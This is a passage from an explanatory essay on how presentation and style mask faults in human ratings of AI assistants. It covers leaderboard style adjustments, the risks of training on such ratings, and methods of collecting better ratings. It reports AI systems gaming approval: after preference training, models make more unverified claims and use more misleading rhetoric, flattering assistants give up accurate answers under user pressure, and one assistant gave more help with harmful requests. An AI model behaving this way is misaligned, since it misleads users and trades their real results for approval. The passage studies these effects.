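The plain sound answer now correctly ranks above the polished faulty one. But it also ranks above the polished sound answer, even though the polished one helps more people. The two polished answers are only half a point apart, so M is still 1.5. To remove masking, the website would need to estimate the effect of style separately for sound and faulty answers, so someone would first have to identify the faulty ones.

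### What ranking websites do now

The style adjustment that Arena described in 2024 uses four measures of style. For each one, it divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Arena acknowledged that length and quality may go together, since showing the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better. It said it hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

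*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. Arena publishes its rankings for text, user-uploaded images, web search and documents both with and without the adjustment. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the website made the unadjusted ranking the default for web search in August 2025, because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

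Arena has also experimented with extending the adjustment to emoji and emotional tone, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published when the website was called LMArena. In May 2026, Arena began correcting for two biases in comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat.

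Style is also closely related to votes on other websites. Scale AI found that answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

The adjustment can move a model much further than that. On Compar:IA in July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. To test whether such changes bring a ranking closer to models' abilities, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their own rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly reduced the agreement with all seven, and the correlation with the broadest one fell from 0.72 to 0.70. Chance could explain each of these differences, so there is no good evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better or worse than the unadjusted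 one.

These benchmarks also can't measure whether the formatting helped the people who voted. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while keeping content fixed can separate bias from useful style. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side until then, which seems sensible. A model that does well only without the adjustment may present information better or may just look better, and readers should know that the rankings can't distinguish between the two.

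### Training on ratings that contain masking

A misleading ranking may lead someone to choose the wrong assistant, but training on the same ratings can make the assistant worse. Suppose an assistant starts with the plain, faulty answer from the invented example, which has a rating of 4.0 and a success rate of 40%. Correcting the fault would raise the rating by 2.0 points and the success rate to 70%. Polishing the answer without correcting it would raise the rating by 2.5 points but the success rate only to 42%. Training on these ratings therefore rewards polish that hides the fault more than it rewards correcting the fault.

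The next round of training starts with polished answers, so correcting the fault adds only half a point, much less than it would in a plain answer. If one rating point equals one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, people prefer the answer without the fault 88% of the time when both answers are plain and 62% when both are polished. A reward model could still learn from the weaker preference, but it would need more votes and could more easily confuse that preference with other influences on the votes.

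Over several rounds, training will probably remove the faults that raters notice and leave more of those that presentation hides. Ratings could keep rising while users' results hardly improve. A developer can reduce this problem by rewarding results directly where possible, for example by running a program to see if it works.

Some evidence shows that training for approval can make answers more misleading. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After training, the share of its answers that got the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. But on a test called Marketplace, the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true statements chosen to mislead. These results fit the concern that polish hides faults, but the study didn't measure that effect, because it didn't compare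 how much the same fault lowered ratings in plain and polished answers.

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when developers use people's votes to improve a model, with ten AI agents acting as the developers. Each agent trained an assistant from the same base model. Visitors compared the assistants' answers, and the agents then had three days to improve their assistants using the votes. Eight of the ten assistants' ratings rose relative to an unchanged reference model, even after adjustment for style. Changes in the assistants' ratings were not clearly related to changes in their benchmark scores (the correlation was −0.19), but ten assistants are too few to measure this well.

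The assistant that started with the lowest rating improved the most. Its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-adjusted gap to the reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. The added length needn't be a bad sign, because many of its earlier answers may have been too short to be useful. Another assistant gained 98 points without writing longer answers, so length wasn't the only way to improve.

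A third assistant gained 68 points but gave much more help with harmful requests, scoring 24.5 on a safety test, up from 2.6. Huang and colleagues had not told the agents to make their assistants safe, and the experiment doesn't show that training on votes caused the change. Still, a higher rating can accompany a serious new fault that few ordinary voters would come across.

### Measuring approval and accuracy separately

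Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both what people thought of an assistant and how accurate it was. They created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. An "objective" version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were flattering to different degrees, and the fourth had no special instructions.

The researchers first tested how accurate each version stayed when a user kept pressing for a different answer. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, and the most flattering one only 8.7%. Yet the objective version got lower ratings for respect and satisfaction from its users than the other three versions got from theirs, and lower ratings for trustworthiness than the ordinary version. Adding flattery to the ordinary version did not significantly raise its ratings, perhaps because it already agreed with users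 a good deal.

The two measurements behind this gap come from different tasks. The accuracy test used factual questions, while the ratings came from 200 people who discussed matters of opinion with the assistants, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. A rater who found the objective version disrespectful may never have seen it give a more accurate answer. The versions differed in content as well as tone, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of presentation.

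In a second task, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them using the assistant's feedback. An AI grader scored the emails without being told which version of the assistant had given the feedback. The scores did not differ significantly between versions. So the version that was most accurate under pressure wasn't clearly more useful for writing emails, and developers shouldn't treat accuracy on one test as a measure of everything users need. Naveed and Fain argue that reliability, users' opinions and the results of users' work should be considered together.

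### Better ways to collect ratings

Several methods can make raters less dependent on presentation. Researchers could test whether one of them reduces masking by repeating the four-version experiment with and without it and checking whether M gets smaller. Lower ratings alone would be weak evidence, since a general warning might take a point off all four versions without changing M.

The most direct way to catch factual errors is to check an answer's claims one by one, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. A rater who has to say whether "the grant closes on 14 March" is true is less likely to be swayed by the rest of the page. But checking every claim takes time, and an answer can leave out something important even if all its claims are true. Checking claims also doesn't show whether the answer was easy to use, so developers need to measure that separately.

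Another option is to put both answers in the same format before people compare them. Arena already hides the models' names, but voters can still see each answer's layout. Removing headings, colours and bold type would help voters compare content without being misled by layout, but it would also remove the benefits of good layout, and one answer may still be more smoothly worded than the other. It also won't work for an interactive page whose controls are part of the answer. Developers could learn more by collecting votes on both the original and plain versions, since any difference would show how much the layout affected the result.

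Ratings should reflect an answer's usefulness better when they are collected after people have used it, since its appearance may matter less with use. Elangovan and colleagues also recommend measuring performance directly. For an assistant that drafts emails, for example, developers should measure how much time people save as well as how much they like the drafts.

The French votes are weak evidence for waiting. When people voted after a single question, a response's odds of winning were 16% higher for each standard deviation of extra bold type, after adjusting for length, language and other formatting. In longer conversations, the odds were only 3% higher. But people chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different needs or cared less about formatting from the start.

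Arena has begun using what people do as well as how they vote. Its ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download a file, express disapproval or ask the agent to try again. These signals come closer to Y than a quick vote does, but they can still miss a hidden fault. Someone might download a neat grant application with the wrong closing date. The developer couldn't learn that the application had failed until the funder decided, and many users would never report back. For credence qualities, such as the accuracy of advice about tenancy law, even a long wait may not reveal the fault.

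Raters can judge accuracy sooner if they have evidence to check an answer against. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, but people did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

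The researchers then tested ten ways for the AI to help people with the difficult sentences. Showing only search results and quotations from sources worked best, and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. People judged only about one sentence in seven, so even a large improvement in their work could raise the overall figure only slightly. When the AI also showed its verdict and how confident it was, people relied on the AI too much, including when it was wrong.

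This suggests that developers should give raters the evidence and let them reach their own verdict. However, Jain and colleagues did not compare plain and polished answers, so we don't know how much the evidence reduces masking. They also found that, as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and assistance that pushed them towards a verdict began to make them less accurate. Developers would therefore need to keep testing whether the assistance still works.
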